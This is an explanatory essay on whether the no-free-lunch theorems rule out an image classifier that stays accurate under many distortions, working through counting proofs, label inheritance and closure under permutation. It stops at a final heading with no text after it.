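# The no-free-lunch theorem and robustness across many input distributions

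## What is the question, and where does it come from?

The no-free-lunch theorems are a group of mathematical results about algorithms that learn from examples or search for good solutions. David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute proved the first of them in the 1990s. Wolpert (2020) summarizes them in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* as showing that all algorithms perform equally well if every possible problem is equally likely. An algorithm that beats another on some problems therefore loses to it on others. People often apply this to inputs instead of problems, and speak of a single theorem under which a system that does better on some inputs must do worse on others.

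The question is whether the no-free-lunch theorem rules out a computer vision program that can name the objects in all the imperfect pictures that fog, shaky hands and poor light produce. No such program could exist if gaining accuracy on blurred pictures always meant losing accuracy on noisy ones. Robert Geirhos and colleagues addressed the question in a two-sentence footnote to *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), which compares people with artificial neural networks on distorted photographs. They answered that the theorem does not rule it out, because only distorted photographs matter for object recognition and people already cope with many distortions.

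### One photograph in three versions

A classifier is a fixed rule that assigns a label to every possible input. Here the inputs are images and the labels are words such as "dog", "truck" or "bottle". The classifier labels a clear photograph of a dog, blurred and noisy versions of that photograph, and even a screenful of random dots. Geirhos and colleagues used 16 labels. When the 16 categories are equally frequent, random guessing is right 6.25% of the time, which is called the chance level.

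A learning algorithm is a procedure that takes labelled examples and returns a classifier. In the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) write A(S) for the classifier that algorithm A returns from training examples S. The notation is useful because, in everyday use, "model" can mean either the algorithm or the classifier. If someone applies the same algorithm first to clear photographs and then to noisy ones, they get two classifiers, A(clear) and A(noisy). These may well disagree about a blurred photograph of a dog that was in neither training set.

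What makes an answer right is the labelling, an assignment of a correct label to every possible input. The technical literature usually says "target function" and writes it f. The labelling belongs to the problem, and the learning algorithm has access to it only through the examples. An input distribution, D, fixes how probable each input is in a given setting: sharp holiday snapshots have one distribution, pictures from a camera with a smeared lens have another. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David define the error of a classifier h relative to both D and f:

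error of h = the probability, when x comes from D, that h(x) ≠ f(x)

Accuracy is one minus this number. Because the definition includes D, accuracy can change when D changes, even if the classifier doesn't. The same classifier might be right about 95 of 100 clear photographs, 60 of 100 blurred ones and 10 of 100 noisy ones.

A distortion, which many authors call a "corruption", is a change to an image that doesn't depend on the image's label. Geirhos and colleagues blurred images with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. To add noise, they turned the image grey, reduced its contrast to 30%, and added a separate random number to each pixel. On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, the contrast step changes a value v to 0.3v + 0.35. If the dog's fur has the value 0.8 and the wall behind it 0.2, this step changes them to 0.59 and 0.41.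 At one of the stronger noise settings, the random number lies between −0.35 and 0.35, so a fur pixel can end up between 0.24 and 0.94 and a wall pixel between 0.06 and 0.76. These ranges mostly overlap, so a single pixel gives little indication of whether it belongs to the dog, although the outline may still be visible across thousands of pixels.

Both recipes would distort a picture of a truck in the same way as a picture of a dog. Each distorted picture keeps the original's label, so "dog" is the right answer for all three versions. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, uses "irrelevant perturbation" for a change that preserves the true class and "relevant perturbation" for one that alters it.

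An adversarial perturbation is something else: a change that someone chooses, with knowledge of the label, in order to cause an error. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the difference into two formulas. With h for the classifier, c for a corruption, y for the correct label and δ for a small added change, they read:

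corruption robustness = the average over c of P[h(c(x)) = y]

adversarial robustness = the minimum over all small δ of P[h(x + δ) = y]

The average in the first line weights each corruption by its approximate frequency in the real world. The minimum in the second line is taken over all the small changes anyone could make, so it reflects the worst one. Geirhos and colleagues were concerned with distortions, and they make no claim in their footnote about resistance to an adversary.

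Robustness generally means how well accuracy holds up when the input distribution changes. Average accuracy can hide a failure on one distortion. A classifier with 90% accuracy on nine distortions and chance-level accuracy on a tenth still averages about 82%. "Many distortions at once" is a stricter requirement, because the same classifier has to do well on each of them. D₁ is the distribution of clear photographs, D₂ of blurred ones, D₃ of noisy ones, and so on. A given accuracy is feasible in principle across these distributions if some classifier reaches it on every one. This definition doesn't address whether any known learning algorithm would find that classifier, particularly without training examples of every distortion. A distortion that is absent from the training examples is called unseen.

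### Why a paper about vision needed a reply to a theorem

Geirhos and colleagues first compared people with three well-known networks that other researchers had trained on ordinary photographs. People were more robust on nearly all of the twelve kinds of image degradation tested. The team then tried the obvious remedy of training on distorted images, using a separate network trained from scratch for each distortion. Each network beat the human observers on the distortion it had trained on. In a few cases, training on one distortion slightly improved accuracy on another, but in other cases accuracy fell below that of a network of the same design trained only on ordinary colour photographs. The footnote is attached to the sentence that reports this drop in accuracy.

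In NIPS's published reviews of the paper (2018), one referee called the overall conclusions unsurprising because networks should be expected to do poorly on data they weren't trained on. That expectation explains why a network trained on noise would remain bad at blur, but it explains less well why training on noise would make a network worse at blur. In the second case, the network seems to have traded accuracy on blur for accuracy on noise, which will remind readers of the no-free-lunch theorem if they know it as a law of such trades.

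Geirhos and colleagues presented human performance as a standard for machines to reach. They listed network design, training data and training methods as possible reasons why machines fell short, all of which engineers can hope to improve. But if that reader was right and the losses were an instance of a mathematical law, improving a system on one distortion would always make it worse on another, and human performance would make no sense as a goal for a single system.

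### The argument and its three claims

The authors begin the footnote with the no-free-lunch theorem, writing that better performance on some input is "necessarily accompanied by worse performance on other ...". They answer that they are interested only in "a narrow subset of the possible input space", namely distorted natural images. They add that the human observers they measured were highly accurate across distortions, which indicates that good performance on many distortions simultaneously is possible in principle.

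Three separate claims are packed into this, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

1. The trade-off claim is about mathematics. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, a gain on some inputs always brings a loss on others.
2. The restriction claim is about which inputs count. Photographs and their distorted versions make up a small part of all possible images, so a trade-off across all possible images need not be a trade-off among blurred, noisy and clear photographs.
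3. The human-accuracy claim is about what exists. People recognise objects accurately under many distortions, so a single system can do so.

The second half of the restriction claim is a reconstruction. Geirhos and colleagues write only that their interest is narrow, and don't explain why this should help. Presumably they think any unavoidable losses can fall on inputs nobody cares about. A classifier could do well on clear, blurred and noisy pictures of a dog, and do worse on images of random dots in exchange.

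The human-accuracy claim has a different logical role from the other two. If people really are as accurate as claimed, then such accuracy is possible and no correct theorem can rule it out, even if the restriction claim is confused. The restriction claim could at most remove an obstacle, because showing that the theorem permits a robust classifier doesn't show that one exists. Most of the positive case in the footnote therefore comes from the experiments with people, so it matters how accurate those people were and on which images.

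Geirhos and colleagues draw two conclusions from people's accuracy. The one in the footnote concerns many distortions at once. The other, elsewhere in the paper, goes further and concerns unseen distortions. They point out that people have met some distortions in the course of evolution and their own lives, but had certainly never met many of the exact manipulations in the experiment. From this they infer that a high level of generalisation is possible in principle. A classifier might handle many distortions without generalising to unseen ones. For example, it might handle blur, noise and low contrast only because its training examples included all three, and then fail on a fourth distortion.

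When Geirhos and colleagues wrote, people were the natural example of a broadly robust system. Machines have since become candidates too, because the best models match or outperform human observers on the deliberately unfamiliar distortions in the *LAION-C* test set (2025).

The trade-off claim still circulates in several forms. Liu interprets the theorem by relating a model's accuracy on one input distribution to its accuracy on perturbed versions of it. She also describes "incompatible noise", where training a model to withstand one type of noise makes it less robust to another, which is close to what Geirhos and colleagues saw in their specialist networks. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) write in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that a learner that beats chance in some "environments" must underperform in others. The theorem also came up in a public quarrel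 in December 2025 between Yann LeCun, who had called the idea of general intelligence nonsense, and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind. As The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis granted that any finite system needs some specialisation around the distribution it is learning, but maintained that a general architecture could still learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The footnote's argument depends on how much specialisation the theorem demands, and whether specialising "around photographs" would be enough.

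### Which theorem?

Geirhos and colleagues cite Wolpert and Macready (1997), *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, for the theorem. That paper is about search algorithms, which try candidates one at a time and use the costs observed so far to choose the next. For example, a search algorithm might look for the cheapest delivery route while examining as few routes as possible. This kind of search doesn't involve labelled photographs or produce a classifier. A cost function assigns a cost to every candidate, and Wolpert and Macready prove that any two search algorithms have the same average performance across all possible cost functions.

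The result about learning had appeared a year earlier. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compares learning algorithms by their off-training-set error, the error rate on inputs that were not among the training examples. In the dog example, only photographs that the algorithm had not been trained on would count. Loosely speaking, Wolpert shows that for any two learning algorithms, each has the lower expected off-training-set error on as many labellings as the other does.

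The substitution is understandable because the 1997 paper is extremely well known, with more than 10,000 citations by the summer of 2020 according to Wolpert, and because Wolpert and Macready say they chose the name "no free lunch" partly to emphasise the parallel with the earlier results on learning. But the 1996 paper is the one to consult for a question about classifiers. The trade-off in the footnote is between inputs, whereas in both papers it is between whole problems, which are cost functions in the 1997 paper and labellings in the 1996 paper.

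## What does the no-free-lunch theorem prove?

The balance between labellings comes from counting, and for learning algorithms the proof is very short. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k labels, and a learning algorithm receives the correct labels of m of the inputs. A labelling fits these examples if it agrees with all of them. On each of the other n − m inputs, a fitting labelling can have any of the k labels. The number of labellings that fit is therefore k multiplied by itself n − m times:

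number of labellings that fit = k^(n−m)

If one unseen input, such as a blurred photograph, is labelled "dog", the other n − m − 1 unseen inputs can each have any of the k labels. So k^(n−m−1) of the labellings that fit the training data make the photograph a "dog". The count is the same for "truck" and every other label, so each label is correct in exactly 1/k of the labellings that fit.

Ebtekar and colleagues present the theorem in this form and point out that it applies to any algorithm that depends only on the training data. All the labellings that fit the training data produce the same training examples, so the algorithm returns the same classifier whichever labelling is correct. The label this classifier gives the blurred photograph is right under 1/k of those labellings. With 16 labels, this is the chance level of 6.25%.

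Their example has 19 inputs and 19 labels, both numbered from 0 to 18. In the training examples, 4 has the label 4, 8 has the label 8 and 11 has the label 11. About 288 quintillion labellings fit these three examples, and they divide equally among the 19 possible labels for 0, with about 15 quintillion for each. Most people would expect 0 to have the label 0, which fits the rule "the label of x is x". The rule "the label of x is the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19" also fits the examples, but it gives 0 the label 9. The examples alone give no reason to choose one rule over the other. A preference for the simpler one is an inductive bias, which means anything that makes a learning algorithm favour one labelling of unseen inputs over another.

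### Three images and eight labellings

In a small example, there are two labels, "dog" and "truck", and the training examples cover every image except a blurred, a noisy and a low-contrast version of one photograph. These three images can be labelled in eight ways, and the last column gives the score of a classifier that labels all three "dog".

| Labelling | Blurred | Noisy | Low contrast | Right answers |
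|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | dog | dog | 3 |
| 2 | dog | dog | truck | 2 |
| 3 | dog | truck | dog | 2 |
| 4 | truck | dog | dog | 2 |
| 5 | dog | truck | truck | 1 |
| 6 | truck | dog | truck | 1 |
| 7 | truck | truck | dog | 1 |
| 8 | truck | truck | truck | 0 |

The classifier gets all three images right in one labelling, two right in three labellings, one right in three, and none right in one. That makes 12 right answers out of 24, an average accuracy of one half. Any other classifier has the same scores in a different order. For example, one that labels the low-contrast image "truck" and the other two "dog" gets its perfect score on labelling 2 and its zero on labelling 7, but still gets 12 answers right in total.

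Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, find the same 1, 3, 3, 1 pattern when someone predicts on each of three mornings whether breakfast will be tasty and learns the answer before making the next prediction. There are 128 rules for turning past breakfasts into predictions, including "expect the same as yesterday" and "expect the opposite". Every rule has the 1, 3, 3, 1 pattern over the eight possible histories, so the feedback gives no rule an advantage.

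Adding more possible labels lowers the average accuracy, but it is still the same for every classifier. With 16 labels, there are 4,096 ways to label three images. Any classifier gets all three right in 1 of these labelings, two right in 45, one right in 675 and none right in 3,375, so its average accuracy is 6.25%.

### Three theorems with one name

Wolpert's 1996 theorem extends this count from one set of training examples to the whole process of drawing examples and learning from them. For two labels, and for every learning algorithm and every number of training examples short of the full set of inputs, it comes to this:

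average off-training-set error = 1/2

Algorithms tie exactly only if the training inputs are left out when measuring error. Otherwise, an algorithm that memorised its examples would beat one that ignored them, because it could repeat the stored answers.

The average is uniform, so every labelling has equal weight. If labels are partly random, so that an image counts as a dog only with some probability, every probability from 0 to 1 has equal weight, separately for each image. The input distribution D can be anything. Sterkenburg and Grünwald state the theorem in an appendix for every distribution over a finite or countable set of inputs. It therefore holds for a distribution made up entirely of distorted photographs, as long as the average still includes all the ways of labelling them.

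The theorem also requires the loss function, which assigns a penalty to each combination of predicted and correct label, to be what Wolpert calls "homogeneous". This means that the list of possible penalties is the same whichever label the classifier predicts. Zero-one loss, which corresponds to accuracy, meets this condition. It assigns a penalty of 0 to a right answer and 1 to every wrong answer. In *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, a reply to Wolpert, the philosopher Gerhard Schurz argues that homogeneity is too strong a condition, and distinguishes a weaker theorem with a less strict condition.

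Without such a condition, some algorithms can have a lower average loss than others. Wolpert (1995) gives the example of quadratic loss, which is the square of the distance between prediction and truth. If the labels are 0 and 1, a prediction of 0 or 1 has a loss of 0 when right and 1 when wrong, which averages 0.5. A prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 either way, so an algorithm that always predicts 0.5 has half the average loss of one that always predicts 0 or 1. Something similar could happen in object recognition if mistaking a dog for a wolf were penalized less than mistaking it for a truck, because some labels would then be safer guesses than others. Geirhos and colleagues counted right answers, so their measure satisfies the condition.

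The theorem counts errors only on inputs outside the training set, while most of learning theory counts errors on all inputs, but the difference between the two measures is usually tiny. Sterkenburg and Grünwald consider equally probable inputs with 40 yes-or-no features and up to a million training examples. The two measures then differ on average by less than about one in a million, because a new input is almost never one of the training inputs. The uniform average has a much larger effect than the choice of error measure.

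Wolpert and Macready's 1997 theorem is about search and involves no labels or loss function. Suppose there are three delivery routes, each either cheap or expensive, which makes eight possible cost functions. A search algorithm examines one route and then one of the other two, and its second choice may depend on the first result. It can find two cheap routes, a cheap one then an expensive one, an expensive one then a cheap one, or two expensive ones, and each of these outcomes occurs under two of the eight cost functions. Every search algorithm therefore finds a cheap route within its first two looks under exactly six of the eight.

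Wolpert and Macready prove this for any finite set of candidates and any finite set of costs. They assume that all cost functions have equal weight, that repeat visits to a candidate don't count, and that performance is measured only by the costs found, which excludes running time. Two algorithms tie in total, but they needn't win and lose by the same margins. As Wolpert explained in 2020, an algorithm "loses on as many" problems as it wins only if each win or loss counts in proportion to its size. One algorithm can beat another by a certain margin on some cost functions and never lose by that margin on any, as long as its smaller losses make up the difference.

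Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe Wolpert and Macready's theorems as "rather different" from the one in their own textbook, which is about a worst case instead of an average. It covers two labels and zero-one loss, and it counts errors on all inputs, including those in the training set. Let A be any learning algorithm, and let the number of training examples, m, be less than half the number of possible inputs. Then there is a problem, consisting of an input distribution and a labelling, such that

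1. some classifier has zero error on the problem, and
2. with probability at least 1/7, the classifier A(S) has an error of at least 1/8.

The proof again counts labellings. It uses 2m equally probable inputs and ignores all others. The m training examples cover at most half of these inputs. For any input they don't cover, the labellings can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only on that input. Both labellings produce the same training examples, so the algorithm returns the same classifier for both, and this classifier is wrong about the input under exactly one of them. Over all labellings, the algorithm is therefore wrong about each unseen input half the time. Since at least half of the inputs are unseen, the average error is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. So for at least one labelling, the error averages at least 1/4 over random training sets. Since that error can't exceed 1, it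 must be at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, which gives the numbers in the theorem.

This theorem proves that every algorithm does badly on some problem that another algorithm solves perfectly. The second algorithm could, for example, always return the right classifier for that problem, whatever the training examples are. The uniform average is only a step in the proof, and the theorem does not establish how often such problems come up. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) formalises the result so that a computer can check each step.

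The lower bound on expected error rises as the training examples cover a smaller fraction of the inputs. In an exercise, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David replace the 1/4 with 1/2 − 1/(2r) when there are at least r times as many inputs as examples. With a hundred times as many, some problem gives the algorithm an expected error of at least 49.5%, which is hardly better than tossing a coin.

These bounds use input distributions that spread probability evenly. *Overfitting has a limitation* (Suzuki and Wang, 2025) proves a version for uneven distributions. In this version, the number of examples needed for learning is on the order of the exponential of the distribution's Rényi entropy. Rényi entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and for N equally probable cases its exponential is N. If most of the probability falls on a few cases, the theorem does not rule out learning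 from far fewer examples.

### Does a gain on one image cost accuracy on another?

We can test the trade-off claim in Geirhos and colleagues' footnote with the table of eight labellings. Only one row can be correct, and if it is the first, a classifier that labels everything "dog" is right about all three images. Being right about the blurred version doesn't make it any less accurate on the noisy one. However many images there are, as long as each has one correct label, a classifier that assigns those labels has perfect accuracy on clear, blurred and noisy photographs.

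An imperfect classifier can also improve on one input without getting worse on others. Suppose it labels the blurred dog "truck" and is right about everything else. If an engineer corrects that one output, accuracy on the blurred image rises and every other output stays the same. A theorem about averages over possible true labellings can't rule this out, because the true labelling is fixed here.

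Every column of the table has four dogs and four trucks, so the classifier that always answers "dog" is right about each of the blurred, noisy and low-contrast images in four rows. Any other classifier is also right about each image in four rows, so average accuracy on one image does not come at the expense of another. With k labels, average accuracy on each unseen image is 1/k, whatever the classifier does on the other images.

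Success on one image doesn't make failure on another more likely either. In the four rows where the blurred image is a dog, the noisy image is a dog twice and a truck twice. So if the classifier is right about the blurred image, its chance of being right about the noisy one is still one half. A trade-off between the two images would lower that chance below one half.

If the classifier changes its label for the blurred image from "dog" to "truck", it gains accuracy in the four labellings where that image is a truck and loses accuracy in the four where it is a dog. Its accuracy on the noisy image doesn't change. The theorem therefore makes a loss unavoidable across possible labellings of the same image, but not across different images under one labelling.

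This settles only whether a classifier with high accuracy under many distortions can exist. Finding one is harder, and the textbook theorem does apply to that problem. An algorithm with an unsuitable inductive bias may return a poor classifier even though a perfect one exists. If its bias suits blurred images but not noisy ones, it may do well only on the blurred ones. In principle, though, a different algorithm can do well on both.

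More charitably, Geirhos and colleagues may have used "input" in the footnote to mean the whole problem that someone gives to a learning algorithm. Their sentence would then be close to Wolpert and Macready's statement that an algorithm that does well on one class of problems "necessarily pays for that with degraded performance" on all the others. That statement is correct for averages over every possible problem. An algorithm that tends to give a blurred photograph the same label as the clear one will do well on problems where blurring leaves the correct label unchanged, and badly on imaginary problems where blurring a photograph of a dog changes its correct label to "truck". The "narrow subset" that interests Geirhos and colleagues would be a set of problems, and the poor performance could be confined to problems outside it.

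This reading makes the sentence defensible but no longer connects it to the experiment. When a network trained on one distortion lost accuracy on another, the correct labels stayed the same, since a distorted picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog. Accuracy varied between distortions under a single labelling, so the theorem neither predicts nor explains the loss.

### Are all learning algorithms equivalent?

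Wolpert drew a broader conclusion from his theorem, that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". One of his examples compares cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning algorithms, with anti-cross-validation. In cross-validation, a researcher holds back some of the training examples, tests each candidate algorithm on them and keeps the one with the fewest errors. In anti-cross-validation, the researcher keeps the one with the most errors. Wolpert's 1996 theorem implies that, loosely speaking, anti-cross-validation does better than cross-validation on as many labellings as it does worse.

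Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the mathematics but reject the conclusion. They object to the uniform average, which they regard as an assumption that learning is impossible. Suppose that a thousand blurred photographs of dogs are all labelled "dog". If the only labels are "dog" and "truck" and every labelling is equally probable, the next blurred photograph of a dog still has a probability of one half of being labelled "truck", and a million examples would not change that. Rao and colleagues made a similar criticism in 1995, describing the uniform case as a random universe in which all algorithms do equally badly, but only because there is nothing to learn.

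Sterkenburg and Grünwald support this with an apparent contradiction between the theorem and ordinary learning theory. Take a finite list of candidate classifiers. One algorithm returns the candidate with the fewest errors on the training examples, and its opposite returns the candidate with the most. Learning theory guarantees that the sensible algorithm's expected error exceeds that of the best candidate by no more than

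√(ln(number of candidates) / (2 × number of examples))

With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, this is about 0.019. The opposite algorithm comes equally close to the worst candidate. Yet under Wolpert's uniform average, both algorithms have an error of one half on new inputs. When there are so many possible inputs that repeats hardly matter, these results can all be true only if the best and worst candidates also have expected errors close to one half. So under the uniform average, almost any list of candidates a researcher might draw up contains none that predicts much better than chance.

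Wolpert wrote in 1996 that nobody can prove one algorithm better than another without an assumption about the correct labelling, but he did not claim that algorithms are equivalent in practice. In 2020 he described the uniform distribution over labellings as a tool for proving results about other distributions, and said he wasn't advocating it. He also maintains that dropping it doesn't help his critics. *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert, 2021) emphasises that there are "as many priors" that favour one algorithm as favour another, where a prior is an assignment of probabilities to the labellings. Someone who rejects the uniform prior still has to say why the true one should favour their algorithm.

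The argument about priors is weaker than it looks because it rests on another uniform average. Suppose there are only two labellings, with probabilities p and 1 − p. If every value of p from 0 to 1 has equal weight, the average value of p is one half, so the two labellings are again equally probable on average. Wolpert's general proof has the same structure, since by symmetry each labelling has the same probability when averaged over all priors. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the original objection also applies to this average, because nobody has given a reason to weight all priors equally. They add that it is unclear what a probability distribution over labellings would describe. If it represents someone's beliefs, the choice of a uniform distribution needs defending, and if it represents physical chance, Wolpert needs to explain what process generates the labellings.

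Wolpert also holds that anyone who uses a particular algorithm must show that the real world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald instead hold that Wolpert must justify his claim that algorithms are equivalent, because it depends on his weighting. They seem to be right about that claim. A tie under one weighting doesn't make two algorithms equivalent in general, and symmetry alone is a poor reason to choose a weighting under which evidence is useless. But Wolpert's more modest point still holds, that training examples alone can't show that an algorithm will do well on inputs outside them.

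Sterkenburg and Grünwald replace the claim that all algorithms are equivalent with a weaker one, that no algorithm working from data alone succeeds on every problem that some such algorithm can solve. The textbook theorem is one instance of this weaker claim, which still allows some algorithms to be better than others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate this with results that Gordon Belot collected in 2021 on predicting infinite sequences of zeros and ones. For several standards of good prediction, every computable method has a rival that succeeds on all the same sequences and on others too, so no computable method is best.

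## Why does it matter that the images are distorted photographs?

Geirhos and colleagues answered the theorem by narrowing the inputs to distorted natural images. This is not enough by itself, because Ebtekar and colleagues' counting argument applies to any finite set of inputs with at least one unseen member. Suppose the only possible inputs are 10,000 blurred photographs, and a learning algorithm has the correct labels for 9,999 of them. If any label might still be correct for the last one, the algorithm's accuracy on it stays at chance level, as it would if the set also included images of random dots.

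Testing on more blurred photographs doesn't help either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a statistician who picks labellings at random from those that fit the training examples, and tests each on held-out inputs until one does well. With 16 labels and five held-out photographs, a random labelling gets all five right about once in a million tries. A labelling that passes still has only a one-in-sixteen chance of getting the next photograph right.

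The unavoidable losses can't all fall on images that nobody cares about, because even a small set of images has every possible labelling.

But Geirhos and colleagues also describe the images as natural images "corrupted by distortions". A distorted photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so each distorted image keeps the label of the clear photograph it came from. This restricts the labellings as well as the images.

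### Two photographs and their blurred versions

In a small example, the training data are a clear photograph of a dog and a clear photograph of a truck, both correctly labeled, and the task is to label a blurred version of each. One algorithm, "copy", gives each blurred image the label of its original. Another, "swap", gives it the other label, and a third always answers "dog". The table shows how many of the two blurred images each algorithm gets right.

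| Correct label of blurred dog photo | Correct label of blurred truck photo | Copy | Always "dog" | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | truck | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| dog | dog | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| truck | truck | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| truck | dog | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If the blurred images can have any labels, all four rows are possible. Across those rows, each algorithm gets 4 of 8 answers right, an average of one half, as the theorem requires. If each blurred image keeps the label of its original photograph, only the top row is possible. In that row, copy gets both images right, always "dog" gets one right, and swap gets neither right.

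If each distorted image must inherit the label of its original photograph, the number of excluded labellings grows very quickly with the number of images. Two photographs with twelve distorted versions each give 24 distorted images, and with 16 labels there are about 8 × 10²⁸ ways to label them. Only one of these gives every distorted image the same label as its original.

Inheritance also shows what is feasible in principle. Suppose that a classifier h has an error of 5% on clear photographs. Let g be the classifier that gives each distorted image the label h gives its original:

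g(c(x)) = h(x), for every clear photograph x and every distortion c

As long as no image has two possible originals that h labels differently, the classifier g has an error of 5% on blurred photographs, 5% on noisy ones, and so on. Under this condition, if an accurate classifier for clear photographs exists, so does one that is equally accurate under every distortion on the list. This doesn't show how to compute g from the pixels of a noisy image.

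Inheritance means that the right answer for a clear photograph is also the right answer for all its distorted versions, but it doesn't explain how anyone recognises the clear photograph. In practice, a test image is usually a distorted version of a photograph that was not in the training set either. If the clear photograph of a new dog could have any label, so could its blurred version, and every algorithm would be back at chance level on both. An algorithm therefore needs some other inductive bias to get the new clear photograph right.

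### For which sets of problems do all algorithms tie?

In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved exactly which restrictions break the tie between search algorithms. Igel and Toussaint explain their result, known as the sharpened no-free-lunch theorem, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. If all the functions in a set are equally likely, as the cost functions are in the delivery-route example, then all search algorithms have the same average performance on the set if and only if it is closed under permutation.

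A set of functions is closed under permutation if shuffling any member's values among the inputs always produces a function in the set. In symbols, for every f in the set and every permutation π of the inputs, f(π(x)) is also in the set.

For example, suppose that exactly one of three routes, A, B and C, is cheap. The three possible cost functions form a closed set, because moving the low price to another route gives another of the three. Any search algorithm that never checks the same route twice needs two looks on average to find the cheap one. If C is never cheap, the two remaining cost functions don't form a closed set, since a shuffle could move the low price to C. An algorithm that tries A and then B then needs 1.5 looks on average, while one that tries C first needs 2.5.

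Shuffling can turn a cost function into any other with the same number of cheap routes, but it can't change that number. With three routes, the eight cost functions therefore fall into four groups, with zero, one, two or three cheap routes. A closed set contains either all of a group or none of it. There are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 ways to choose at least one of the four groups, and 2⁸ − 1 = 255 ways to choose at least one of the eight functions. So 15 of the 255 non-empty sets are closed, or about 6%.

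With four routes, there are 16 cost functions in five groups, and 31 of the 65,535 possible sets of functions are closed, or less than 0.05%. With eight routes, 511 of about 10⁷⁷ sets are closed. Igel and Toussaint prove in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* that G groups always give 2^G − 1 closed sets. They also extended the theorem to functions that aren't equally likely. All search algorithms then tie if and only if the functions within each group are equally likely, however likely the group as a whole is.

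Igel and Toussaint conclude from the count, much as the footnote does, that someone who says "I'm only interested in a subset F of all possible functions" will almost certainly escape the theorem if F is chosen at random from all the possible sets. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, objects that nobody chooses problems this way. Any particular set, including the one that contains the real problems, is extremely improbable under a random choice. The rarity of closed sets therefore doesn't show that real problems escape the theorem.

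Igel and Toussaint have a better argument, which relies on structure among the inputs. Suppose that some pairs of inputs are neighbours and others are not, and that no function in the set takes its two most different values on neighbouring inputs. Then the set can't be closed under permutation, because shuffling a function's values could put those two on neighbouring inputs.

The same reasoning applies to inherited labels if we treat a clear photograph and its blurred version as neighbours. Suppose the clear and blurred images of a dog are both labelled "dog", and the clear and blurred images of a truck are both labelled "truck". If we swap the labels of the blurred dog and the clear truck, neither blurred image has the same label as its original. The set of labellings in which blurred images inherit their labels is therefore not closed under permutation.

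### The matching condition for learning

Closure under permutation determines whether all search algorithms perform equally well on average, but not whether all learning algorithms do. Suppose exactly one of three images is a dog and the other two are trucks. The three possible labellings form a closed set, so all search algorithms tie. A learning algorithm sees the label of one image, chosen at random, and has to label the other two. Averaged over all the cases, an algorithm that always answers "truck" labels about two thirds of the unseen images correctly, compared with about one third for an algorithm that always answers "dog".

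For accuracy on unseen images, the condition for a tie is that the training examples leave every label equally probable for every unseen image:

P(f(x) = y, given the training examples) = 1/k, for every unseen image x and every label y

If all k labels are equally probable for every unseen image, any answer has a 1/k probability of being right, so no algorithm can do better than another in expected accuracy. But if one label is more probable than another for some unseen image, an algorithm that picks the more probable label has higher expected accuracy than one that picks the less probable label and otherwise gives the same answers, provided the image can come up in the test.

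This condition can hold even when some labellings are ruled out. If only the top and bottom rows of the table above are possible, and they are equally probable, half the labellings are excluded, but each blurred image is still as likely to be a dog as a truck. Copy scores 2 in one row and 0 in the other, and always "dog" scores 1 in both, so they tie again on average. Inheritance breaks the tie because it also excludes the bottom row, so the blurred dog photograph is certain to be a dog.

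Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that learning algorithms still tie under some non-uniform distributions, but only if those distributions keep a certain symmetry. Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995) write in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* that there is no prior reason to believe such symmetries exist. Distorted photographs lack this symmetry, because it would require a blurred picture of a dog to be as likely to show a truck as a dog.

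### Knowing that the tie is broken doesn't show who wins

Wolpert denies that an uneven distribution over problems shows which algorithm to use. His argument rests on a formula for performance that multiplies two lists of numbers term by term and adds up the results. One list describes the algorithm and the other describes the world. For accuracy on a single image, it comes to

expected accuracy = the sum over all labels y of P(the algorithm answers y) × P(y is correct)

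An algorithm does well if its high values fall on the problems that are likely to occur, which Wolpert calls being "aligned" with the distribution over problems.

Suppose that blurred images keep their labels with probability 0.9, and that otherwise "dog" and "truck" are exchanged. Copy then has an expected accuracy of 90% and swap has 10%. If the probability is 0.1 instead, these accuracies are reversed. Both distributions are equally far from uniform, so knowing only that the distribution is uneven gives no reason to prefer copy to swap. McDermott makes a similar distinction between problems whose structure helps an algorithm, deceptive problems whose structure misleads it, and random problems with no structure, which are by far the most numerous.

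Wolpert's point counts against answering the theorem only by saying that real problems are special. It has less force against label inheritance, which specifies how they are special. In the experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, each photograph had its category before the computer distorted it, and it kept that category afterwards. The probability of keeping the label was therefore 1 by design, and copying the original photograph's label was the right rule.

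A learning algorithm can't follow that rule directly, though, because it receives only pixels and isn't told which clear photograph a noisy image came from. It needs an inductive bias that leads it to treat a noisy image of a dog like a clear one.

McDermott argues that existing general-purpose search methods may already suit the problems people care about, so each problem may not need a new algorithm. Something similar may be true of vision, since blur, noise and low contrast don't change an image's label, and a bias towards ignoring such changes would help with all three.

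### What if training and test images never overlap?

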